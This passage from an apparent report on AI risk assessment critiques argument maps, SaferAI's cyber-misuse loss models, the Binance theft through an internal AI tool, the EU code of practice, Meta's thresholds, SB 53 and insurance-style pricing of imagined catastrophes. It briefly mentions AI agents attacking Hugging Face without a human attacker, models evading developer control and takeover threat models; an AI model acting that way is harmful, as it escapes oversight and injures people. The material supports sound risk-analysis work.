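The reported accuracy is encouraging but poorly established. An appendix, *The Validation Frontier*, gives scores of about 0.75 to 0.80 for recovering the structure of well-organised arguments, on a scale where 1 means the system missed nothing and invented nothing. The system performed about 20% worse on informal blog posts. The probabilities it extracted were within 15 percentage points of expert estimates in 70% of cases. Yet the main chapter, *AMTAIR*, leaves comprehensive validation to future work and mentions 70–80% structural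 accuracy only as a level at which the system could be useful.

A margin of 15 points is also wide, since any answer from 0% to 20% would pass if experts put a claim at 5%. But people may not do much better than AMTAIR. Two readers who independently mapped the same paper on near-term AI risks agreed almost perfectly on its core structure, but their probabilities differed by up to 30 points. Each reader needed four to six hours, while AMTAIR took less than two minutes.

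The chapter *Discussion* argues that a rough map is better than none, and that the system often fails where the original text is unclear. The second point is persuasive, because anyone programming Barrett and Baum's containment branch would have to choose between "and" and "or".

The thesis is less convincing on policy. In one example, a rule requires developers to prove that an AI is safe before deploying it. The network starts with a 70% chance that they deploy a misaligned system, a figure not among Carlsmith's six estimates. Meyer assumes that the rule cuts this to 10–20%, and reports that existential risk falls from about 5% to about 1.2%. Reducing 5% in the same proportion gives 0.7–1.4%, so the network adds almost nothing to Meyer's guess about how well the rule would work.

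### What the maps changed

The most useful findings came from comparing the structures of scenarios, without using probabilities. Clarke and Martin showed that slow takeover stories depend on strong commercial pressure and that all seven stories assume general, long-term planners. DeepMind's team found a combination missing from the stories it reviewed, and the MTAIR project found that experts lacked common definitions. Researchers can use each of these findings to decide what to examine next.

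The maps mostly rearranged existing opinions, so they add little evidence about the risk itself. A small group of people also produced much of the material. Shah wrote one of the five threat models that DeepMind grouped together, belonged to the team that grouped them, and helped draw the diagram from which MTAIR grew. Clarke helped run the 2020 survey and compare the stories, and Martin and Carlier worked on MTAIR. Agreement between the maps is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between people who reached their views independently.

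Some critics of such models expect a better estimate from asking experts directly for the overall risk. A modeller replies in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, much as defenders of Carlsmith's method do, that an explicit structure shows where people disagree. But finding a disagreement is easier than resolving it. The Forecasting Research Institute held a structured debate between AI sceptics and more worried forecasters. According to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the debate could account for about one percentage point of a roughly 20-point gap in their forecasts of existential catastrophe. The groups were closer on whether AI would do severe harm to humanity over the next thousand years, with medians of 30% and 40%.

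The documented practical effects are modest. Researchers use the classifications in talks and build on one another's diagrams, but it is hard to find a decision that a government or company made differently because of one. The workshop that Jackson and colleagues reported in September 2026 was narrower, concentrating on AI-enabled cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and on only some forms of loss of control. Even for these, the participants listed model structure and validation methods among the open problems.

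## AI-assisted cyberattack: from attack story to estimated losses

In an AI-assisted cyberattack scenario, a criminal group or a government uses AI to help it break into an organisation's computers, then steals money or data, demands a ransom or disrupts a service. Cyberattacks happen every day, so analysts can estimate how often attackers try and how often they succeed. They have no such record for checking the probabilities in takeover scenarios, which describe events that have never happened. Security specialists have also catalogued the stages of a cyberattack. One widely used catalogue, MITRE ATT&CK, sorts attackers' actions under 14 objectives, such as gaining first access to a network. Victims, police forces and security companies report losses in dollars, which gives analysts a common unit of harm.

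### Why a test score is not a measure of risk

AI companies usually judge this danger by testing how well a model performs hacking tasks. Touzet and colleagues object that a capability score is only one input to a risk model. It leaves out how many people would misuse the AI, whom they would attack, whether the defences would hold and what the damage would cost. Aviation regulators, by contrast, can set limits on the risk itself. In the United States, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A score of 55% on a hacking test can't be compared with such a limit.

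Touzet and colleagues also complain that researchers too often build scenarios and estimates separately. Public estimates rarely start from a detailed scenario, so researchers tend to quantify what is easy to measure instead of the steps that matter most. If a scenario has no estimates, decision-makers cannot use it to weigh one danger against another.

Ten months earlier, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), two security researchers at Cisco, had made a related criticism in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They argue that harm depends on both whether a model has an ability and whether attackers adopt it. Attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it cuts their costs, lets them reach more victims, requires little skill or helps them avoid detection.

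Their example is phishing, in which criminals send messages that trick people into giving them access or money. Studies showed that language models could write effective phishing emails, yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out. An industry group that tracks phishing saw a sudden drop that spring, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited attackers, although slow adoption could also explain the figures. Their evidence ends in 2024 and is a poor guide to what attackers do now, but it shows how a test can measure a real ability that has little effect on harm.

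### From a scenario to an annual loss

Touzet and most of her co-authors work at SaferAI, a research organisation. In December 2025, SaferAI published its own attempt to combine scenarios with estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which Swanda co-wrote, applies it in nine models.

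Each model combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a kind of attack. These categories allow hundreds of combinations, so the team kept those that were realistic, common in the past, likely to be affected by AI and different from one another. The attackers range from amateurs with a budget of $1,000 or less to the most capable state agencies. The attacks include invoice fraud, data theft, ransomware (which locks victims' files until they pay), sabotage of electricity companies and espionage.

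For each combination, the team first estimated a baseline, the losses that would occur if AI gave attackers no significant help:

annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The estimate for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses assumed 10 criminal groups, each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success. Multiplying these gives $102 million of damage a year. The 6.4% is the product of the chances of getting through each stage of the attack.

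These inputs are rough, because attackers disclose little about their failures and victims often keep quiet. Published averages for ransom payments, for example, ranged from $106,000 for smaller companies to $3.9 million for companies of all sizes. But the team could check its baseline against other records. Applied to all criminals making this kind of attack, its assumptions imply about $600 million a year in ransoms, compared with the $813 million that the analytics company Chainalysis counted in 2024. Carlsmith had no comparable figure for checking his 5% estimate.

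The next step is to estimate how AI changes each of the four factors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed and each success costs $100,000. The expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts by 50% and the success rate to 15%, there are 1,500 × 0.15 = 225 successes instead of 100. If the damage per success stays the same, the expected loss rises to $22.5 million, or 2.25 times the baseline. The two changes each multiply the loss by 1.5, but a test of hacking skill would be most relevant to the change in success rate.

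The calculation assumes that the extra attempts succeed as often as the others. If they come from beginners who succeed only 5% of the time, there are 150 + 25 = 175 successes, and the loss is 1.75 times the baseline. A high success rate could also attract more attackers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't capture how the two factors vary together.

The team used two benchmarks to connect the factors to AI progress. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that a model must detect, exploit or repair. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to estimate each factor if attackers had an AI that could do every task up to a given difficulty. When a new model comes out, an analyst can find the most difficult task it solves and look up the corresponding risk estimate.

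The benchmarks suit some factors much better than others. No suitable test existed for deceiving people, and the team linked the size of ransom payments to Cybench because some of its tasks involve encryption, though it acknowledged that the connection is probably weak. SaferAI's scenario required a measurement that nobody had made, which is the problem Touzet and colleagues describe.

Finally, a computer ran many simulations, each time picking one expert, drawing a value for every factor from that expert's range and multiplying the values. Using only one expert's answers in each run avoids the fault in Bates's main calculation, which mixed the answers of optimists and pessimists.

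### What the models estimated

The team approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. The experts covered only one of the nine models, which was about ransomware attacks on small businesses. For each factor and difficulty level, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop run by superforecasters and answered again. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates, which took too long to repeat for the other eight models. For those, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security specialists, and one human expert reviewed the answers for implausible values.

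In seven of the nine models, expected losses were higher when attackers had the best AI of October 2025 than when they had no useful AI. The largest proportional increase was in invoice fraud by amateurs. Expected losses were higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks. No single factor explained most of the increase across the models, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

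The two exceptions were ransomware against large companies and state espionage, where AI appeared to reduce losses. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. This lowers the average when the baseline includes a small chance of very large losses, so part of the apparent reduction comes from how they express uncertainty.

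Murray and colleagues give dollar figures for ransomware attacks on small businesses, based on the simulated experts. The ranges in the table contain 90% of the simulated results.

| Quantity | With the best AI of October 2025 | With AI that solves all the benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group each year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
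| Chance of success | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Annual losses | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The $102 million baseline loss and the $103 million most likely loss with 2025 AI are not directly comparable, so their closeness does not mean that AI made no difference. The baseline is the product of single best guesses, whereas $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution with a much higher average. A fair comparison would use the averages of both distributions.

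The upper end of the range for 2025 AI is about 200 times the lower end. This understates the disagreement, because the human experts expected much larger increases from AI than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The two groups' probability estimates differed by only 6% on average. They disagreed mainly about quantities that have no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, for which some simulated estimates were 70% lower.

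It is hard to know which group to trust. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less risk from an AI that could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense if that AI can also solve all the easier ones. One human expert gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked it, and another gave the same answer at every difficulty level. In a small test of the baseline review, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one expert, who objected to all three, which suggests that experts can recognise a wrong baseline. Predicting what an unfamiliar AI will change is a different skill, and the biologists and forecasters badly overestimated how much AI would help laboratory novices.

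Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They publish them so that other experts can identify which ones are wrong. Records of real attacks could also help find errors. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and reported losses stay flat, the model needs revision. They expect real data to clearly support or contradict one of their ransomware models, because it predicts a substantial rise in attacks per group once AI can solve all of BountyBench. The simulated rise for small businesses, from 215 attempts to 250, would be hard to detect. Even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to AI, because attackers and defences are changing at the same time as AI.

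### The Binance theft

In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The previous record for such a theft was $1.5 billion, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). The FBI blamed a North Korean state group, and North Korea rejected the accusation. According to Binance's own account, summarised in The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the attackers used a fake recruitment process to take over an employee's computer. They used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two other engineers' machines, and started the theft nine days later. Binance has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the money.

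Before Binance published this account, specialists quoted in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) saw no sign that the attackers had used AI. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, later argued that the attack was new in using the victim's own AI tool. Security experts more often discuss the AI that attackers bring with them. Segal thought the other parts of the attack did not require language models, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*.

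None of SaferAI's nine models describes this route. In the models, state-backed attackers carry out sabotage and espionage, and only amateurs and criminal groups attack companies for money. More importantly, the benchmark scores represent the abilities of the attacker's AI. The models include a general stage in which an attacker moves from one computer to others, and an expert could have had a company's AI tools in mind when estimating it. But the models would not raise that estimate as more companies give AI tools access to their systems, so an analyst who entered the attackers' AI abilities correctly would still have missed what Segal considered new.

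Murray and colleagues knew that their selection favoured familiar kinds of attack. A Bayesian network can include a "leak" term for omitted causes, but the team set it to zero for simplicity. They judged the bias acceptable for the following 12 months because new kinds of attack would probably make up only a small part of the total risk. The Binance theft happened within that period, as did the attack on Hugging Face, in which AI agents acted without a human attacker.

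However, one theft doesn't refute the judgement. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage a year, so $6.3 billion is a small share. The attackers might also have succeeded without the AI tool. A better model could include the victim's use of AI as a separate variable that affects several stages of an attack. To estimate it, modellers would need to know how many companies run such tools and how much access the tools have, neither of which can be measured by testing an AI model's hacking skill.

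### Dependence between steps, attempts and models

SaferAI's experts estimated the chance that each stage of an attack would succeed, assuming the previous stage had succeeded. The team argues that assuming success at the previous stage is enough, because an attack that has reached one stage must have passed all the earlier ones. This is correct only if the experts consider all those earlier successes when they make each estimate.

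As with Carlsmith's premises, the result is too low if experts take only some of the earlier successes into account. Suppose an attack has ten stages, about as many as in the ransomware model. Each stage has an 80% chance of success against weak defences and a 20% chance against strong ones, and the target is equally likely to have either. The correct chance of completing all ten is 5.4%. An expert who considers only the stage just before would give every stage after the first a 68% chance, which makes the overall estimate 1.6%. This is too low because a run of successes is much stronger evidence of weak defences than a single success. SaferAI reduces the problem by fixing the type of attacker, the type of target and the AI's ability in each model, but organisations of the same type can still have very different defences.

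Separate attempts can also depend on one another. Touzet and colleagues point out that attackers learn from failure, so a model that treats a hundred attempts as independent will underestimate the chance that a later one works. The attackers at Binance learned from a failed attempt. In June, the company's security team caught an earlier intrusion, replaced the engineer's computer and changed the affected passwords, but by then the attackers could see the roles of people on the team managing the company's digital wallets, as The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports. A model that records each stage only as a success or a failure would count the June intrusion as a failure and omit what the attackers learned from it.

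Whole models can overlap too. One of the nine covers criminals who steal passwords and sell them, and its losses include ransomware attacks by the buyers. Adding its losses to those from a ransomware model could count some attacks twice. Murray and colleagues suggest linking such models so that the output of one becomes an input to the next. They have not done this, and they don't offer a figure for total cyber risk. They had to narrow each scenario to make it precise enough to estimate, which left more of the total uncovered.

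### Events without a loss record

Murray and colleagues believe that their method could also work for biological and chemical weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, since analysts can divide each of these into steps and measure the harm. They do not claim this for bias or job losses.

The first obstacle is that the baseline may be zero. If nobody currently carries out a certain kind of attack, multiplying the current number of attacks by any increase from AI still gives zero, so an expert would have to estimate the new number directly. Loss of control cannot happen without AI, so it has no such baseline.

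For biological weapons, the absence of recent large attacks sets only a loose upper limit on the risk. If the yearly chance of such an attack stays the same and 30 years pass without one, an analyst can be 95% confident only that the chance is below about 9.5% a year. That is roughly thirty times the 0.3% that the median expert gave for an epidemic of human origin in 2028. The record therefore can't show whether the experts' figure is too high or too low, and it covers years when AI could give attackers little or no help.

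In biology, Hong and colleagues compared people working with and without AI. SaferAI had no such evidence, so its experts had to guess how much AI would help an attacker. SaferAI hopes to publish predictions before similar trials are run in cybersecurity. Those trials could replace guesses about the success rate, at least for ordinary criminals, but they would provide much less evidence about how many people will attack or how much damage the worst attacks will do.

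Losses from the worst attacks are hard to estimate, even in cybersecurity. SaferAI asked experts about the average damage per attack and their uncertainty about that average. If a few enormous losses make up much of the total, people are likely to set the average too low. The Binance theft was more than four times as large as any earlier crypto theft, so an analyst who took the previous record as the limit would have been badly wrong. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately, and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that losses will exceed a given amount. Kaplan and Garrick preferred a curve showing this chance for each level of loss, but cyberattack records contain the fewest cases at the high-loss end.

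## Scenario requirements in regulation, company policy and insurance

Murray and colleagues wrote their cyberattack scenarios voluntarily, and nobody had to act on the results. In Europe, developers of the most advanced AI models now have a strong legal reason to write such scenarios. Meta decides whether to release a model partly by testing it against such scenarios, and a group at Harvard has proposed that insurers price imagined AI disasters. In each case, somebody has to decide which scenarios count and what consequences they have.

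### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act obliges companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are, roughly, large-scale harms to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The practical details are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. A company that signs the code agrees to do the following before it puts a model on the market:

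1. Identify the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattack; and harmful manipulation.
2. Write scenarios for each risk.
3. Model each risk, building on the scenarios and using at least "state-of-the-art" methods.
4. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm.
5. Decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, and go ahead only if it is.

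Steps 2 to 4 require all three parts of Kaplan and Garrick's triplet, but little precision. One sentence requires the company to write "appropriate" scenarios and lets it choose their number and level of detail. The estimates can be ranges of percentages and euros, or just labels such as "moderate" and "critical". "State-of-the-art" is also a loose standard in a field where Jackson and colleagues still list model structure and validation as open problems.

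The scenarios have the least influence in step 5, where they should matter most. Companies judge the compulsory risks by tiers, which they must define by what the model can do. Including risk estimates in the definition is optional. A company could therefore write careful scenarios, estimate the losses, and then decide based on a capability score, which is the practice that Touzet and colleagues criticise.

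The code also requires the overall risk to be acceptable but gives no method for combining the separate risks. Suppose a company accepts any risk with less than a 2% chance of catastrophe a year, and estimates 1.5% for each of the four compulsory risks. Each risk is acceptable on its own, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 5.9% if the risks are independent and 1.5% if they always occur together. The company therefore can't judge the total without knowing how the risks are related. If it had only rated each risk "moderate", it couldn't calculate even these figures.

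Other parts of the code make it easier to find out that a company was wrong. Signatories must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They must also name foreseeable conditions under which their case for releasing a model would no longer hold. After a serious incident, they must report the chain of events and its root cause to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Officials could then check whether the company's scenarios had described anything similar. Outsiders mostly can't, because companies publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk.

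Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act binds everyone it covers. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the code is an adequate way for companies to show they comply with the Act, although under the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI on 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August*. For existing models, enforcement begins in 2027 (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the EU's plan to delay its separate rules for high-risk AI systems does not directly affect these powers.

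The European Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed the code. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code's measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (quoted in ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*). Meta must therefore show another way that it complies with the Act.

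### Meta's threat scenarios

Meta's own rules give scenarios a more direct role. The company starts from an intolerable outcome, writes threat scenarios that lead to it, and tests whether its model would make one of them possible. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls this kind of rule an outcome-based threshold.

Meta (2025) took this approach in the first version of its framework, which covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In one scenario, AI breaks into a fully patched company network without human help, for much less than criminals charge for the same service. If a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop developing it.

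Center for AI Policy's *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* asks whether a model would "uniquely" enable a scenario if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing. Read literally, the word excludes such a model. If two companies each built a model that could carry out the same attack, neither model would uniquely enable it, so neither company would have to stop development, although an attacker could use either model. The Center also objected that a model had to have every capability a scenario required, so one that removed a single crucial obstacle would not reach the threshold. Meta's next lower threshold could still cover such a model, but it restricted release, not development.

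Meta also reasoned that if a model does not uniquely enable a scenario, that part of the pathway is still a barrier to catastrophe. This doesn't follow, because a model can also fail to be uniquely enabling when attackers already have another way to complete that part, and then it is no longer a barrier.

Meta announced a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*. The new version replaces "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute" in most places.

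| | First version (2025) | Second version (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Critical risk | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta can't reduce the risk | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or release could uniquely enable one and Meta can't reduce the risk |
| Response | Stop development | Continue only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels" |
| High risk | The model gives significant help but doesn't enable a scenario | Release could substantially contribute to a scenario |
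| Response | Don't release until safeguards reduce the risk | Release only with safeguards that reduce the risk |
| Outcomes covered | Those that people can't bring about with existing tools | Those that people can't bring about with existing tools other than general-purpose AI |

The last row matters because, under the first version, a rival's dangerous model could count as an existing tool, so its release might have removed an outcome from Meta's list. The second version prevents this by comparing the world with AI to the world without it. Under this comparison, two companies' models can both contribute substantially to the same attack. But the response to critical risk has become less definite, since Meta decides what level is acceptable.

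"Substantially" is vague too, but Meta's tests make it somewhat more specific. In cybersecurity, a model stays in the lowest risk category if, given ten attempts at each simple hacking challenge, it solves fewer than 75% in every challenge category. This threshold is easy to reach, since a model with only a 13% chance of success per attempt would reach it if the attempts were independent. Meta treats a model that reaches 75% in any category as high-risk until the model has been tested on more realistic tasks, such as taking over a company network without setting off standard alarms. This is hypothesis use, because the scenario leads to a result that someone could observe.

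For loss of control, which the first version did not cover, Meta looked for steps that many pathways share instead of listing possible catastrophes. It chose two: people lose the ability to evaluate a model before release, or to monitor it in operation. RAND used similar reasoning to identify four capabilities that an AI would need whatever method of extinction it used. Meta's approach doesn't require predicting a specific catastrophe, but it simply assumes that one would eventually follow.

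### Harm from a single incident

Both versions of Meta's framework cover only outcomes whose harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta says it handles gradual harms through other processes.

California drew a similar line in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which became law in September 2025. The Act makes the largest developers publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage to or loss of property, "arising from a single incident". In that incident, the model must also do one of these things:

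- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Many large harms fall outside this definition. A hundred separate accidents that each killed 40 people would cause 4,000 deaths, but none would reach the threshold. AI-run scams that took $10,000 each from 500,000 people would cost $5 billion, but each theft would be far too small to count unless a court treated the whole campaign as one incident. Lost jobs are excluded because they are neither injuries nor property damage. So is the voluntary transfer of decisions to AI that Growiec and Prettner describe, at least until it leads to serious injury or damage.

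The list of actions also excludes some sudden losses. The $6.3 billion theft from Binance in October 2026 was about six times the financial limit, but it would probably not meet the condition about human oversight because people directed it.

A fixed limit makes a law easier to apply. A company can check whether a scenario ends with more than 50 people dead or injured, but it would be very hard to show which developer had caused a slow decline in trust in elections. However, companies have no duty under this definition to look for harms that build up gradually.

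The EU's definition of systemic risk does not require the harm to come from a single incident. Signatories of the European Commission's code must report serious harm to even one person's physical or mental health if their model led to it. But they also report incident by incident, so a model that made millions of lives slightly worse might never trigger a report.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

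The US Treasury has required insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive material across part of Atlanta. No such attack has happened, so the insurers could not base their estimates on past claims. Carpenter and colleagues want to do the same for AI, through a process they call dark speculation.

They divide catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. An agency writes a detailed narrative of a new catastrophe, which moves one event from the third group to the second. Underwriters, the specialists who assess risks for insurers, then estimate how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost. The agency adds their figures to its estimate of total risk, publishes the result and starts another narrative. The Atlanta exercise mainly covered losses, so it is a precedent for estimating an event's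 cost but not its frequency.

The calculation uses a compound Poisson process, a simple model from insurance. Catastrophes arrive at random, at a constant average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The total loss up to time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and each Z is the loss from one of them. If a type of event happens λ times a year on average and costs ξ on average, its expected annual loss is λξ. The expected losses from different types of event can be added together:

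expected annual loss = λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂ + λ₃ξ₃ + …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one type of event has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $50 billion, and another has a 0.1% chance and would cost $1 trillion. Their expected annual losses are $0.5 billion and $1 billion, or $1.5 billion in total. If a writer then imagines a third type, and the underwriters give it a 0.2% chance and a cost of $2 trillion, the total rises by $4 billion to $5.5 billion, although the actual risk has not changed.

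The average doesn't show how rare these events are. On the new estimate, about 98.7% of years have none. The chance of losing at least $1 trillion in a year rises from 0.1% to about 0.3%.

Carpenter and colleagues want writers and underwriters to work independently because a frightening narrative could otherwise raise the probability assigned to it. They worry about a "red line event", an imagined catastrophe whose expected loss is high enough that a regulator would ban or delay AI. Sceptical underwriters could read the same narrative and give it a probability close to zero. This safeguard works only if the underwriters stay calm, and the model assumes that their errors shrink as the imagined disaster gets bigger. Tversky and Kahneman's experiment in Istanbul gives some reason to doubt this. Carpenter and colleagues also consider anxious underwriters, and find that an analyst who ignored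 the exercise might then avoid a false alarm.

Complete separation also has a drawback, since writers and underwriters could not learn from one another. Carpenter and colleagues expect this learning to happen over many rounds, but their mathematical model leaves it out. The more the two groups talk, the less independent the underwriters' judgement becomes.

### Whether repetition improves the estimates

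Carpenter and colleagues prove that analysts who skip the exercise underestimate the risk. In the example, an analyst who has a 25% chance of thinking of the third event anyway gives an estimate that is on average $3 billion too low. But the proof measures this error against the result of the exercise, not the true risk. It shows that repetition helps only if the underwriters are right on average. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no reality check" on estimates of events that haven't happened, and they assume the underwriters' errors are random and average zero.

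Suppose instead that the true chance of the third event is 0.02%, a tenth of the underwriters' figure, so its expected annual loss is $0.4 billion. Leaving the event out makes the total $0.4 billion too low, while including it at $4 billion makes the total $3.6 billion too high. If the other estimates are correct, adding an event improves the total only when the estimate of its expected loss is less than twice the true figure.

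That standard is hard to meet. The panel that Parry and colleagues surveyed overestimated novices' success with AI by a factor of about five, even though the question concerned a precisely described laboratory trial.

More rounds would not necessarily help. Averaging a hundred estimates reduces the typical error to a tenth if their errors are random and independent, but if all hundred share a tenfold exaggeration, the average is ten times too high. Underwriters of ordinary risks discover shared mistakes when claims arrive, but for very rare events that could take centuries. An event with a 0.2% annual chance has a 96% probability of not happening in 20 years, compared with 99.6% for an event with a 0.02% annual chance, so 20 years without the event would hardly help distinguish the two probabilities.

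Detailed narratives are also difficult to price, because a bombing on one street corner at 11 o'clock on a particular morning has almost no chance of happening exactly as described. Underwriters therefore have to price a wider class of events, such as radioactive bombs in American cities. If the next narrative describes a similar bomb in Chicago, it belongs to the same class, and adding its expected loss to the total counts the risk twice. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that event types must not overlap, but they don't say which details of a narrative underwriters should use to define each type. Without such a rule, the total could rise with each new narrative the agency writes, even when the risk has already been counted.

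Repeating the process is more likely to widen the range of scenarios that people consider, but this depends on the writers, who may return to familiar or dramatic stories. Carpenter and colleagues recommend using varied teams. They also warn that a long list of priced disasters might make analysts overconfident about disasters that are not on it. The process does not estimate what remains unimagined.

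Some of the benefit doesn't depend on the prices. In one of Carpenter and colleagues' narratives, a terrorist uses AI to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. A reader can see several points where someone could intervene, for instance by treating certain requests to an AI system as a reason to check laboratory supplies. This attention use can be worthwhile even if nobody knows whether the annual probability is one in a thousand or one in a million. But attackers can also read a published narrative, and a misaligned AI might choose a method that nobody has described. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some narratives secret, but then outside experts couldn't check them.

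The model also assumes that one catastrophe doesn't make another more likely. Carpenter and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic, since several attacks may follow the discovery of one software flaw, and damage to a power grid can spread to financial markets. They think later versions could allow for such connections.

The full equation includes a term for losses that accumulate gradually, but by design the writers and underwriters work only on sudden ones. If AI also caused a steady $6 billion a year in small losses, that would exceed the expected cost of all three catastrophes in the example, but the agency would never ask an underwriter about it.

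## Scenarios in which several harms interact

Carpenter and colleagues' insurance model assumes that one catastrophe never makes another more likely, and most of the scenarios described so far involve one main mechanism. Some philosophers object that examining pathways separately can miss much of the danger, because a society might survive each of several harms alone but collapse, or lose control of its future, if they occur together.

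### Decisive and accumulative risk

Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Decisive risk comes from an abrupt, large event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, as in the paperclip story. Accumulative risk builds up from smaller, connected disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh thinks that writers on existential risk have concentrated on decisive risk. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, understands a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total.

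Kasirzadeh compares the two routes using systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. A disturbance starts in one place and spreads along connections. It grows as failures overload other parts or feed back on themselves, and may eventually push the whole system past a tipping point. In one of her examples of feedback, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions.

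| | Decisive risk | Accumulative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent AI | Many AI systems that each cause local problems |
| Spread | Reaches every important part of society | Reaches particular clusters, whose problems then make one another worse |
| Development | Rapid escalation with nothing to counteract it | Society gradually loses its ability to correct itself, then collapses |

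Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of advanced AI development for decisive risk. For accumulative risk, she recommends a network of regulators who monitor separate sectors and share their data, much as financial regulators track threats to the banking system. Laws that apply only to harm from a single incident would miss most of the harm that builds up over time.

Her analysis provides a vocabulary and diagrams but no equations. She acknowledges that researchers still need to build dynamic models of these feedbacks and check them against history and experiments.

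### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a thought experiment set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement, although she discusses surveillance and trust together.

In one scenario, personalised propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible by 2040. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc. People censor themselves when they assume someone is watching.

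In one scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation make it harder to restore order, while AI systems in hospitals and communications networks begin to fail. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

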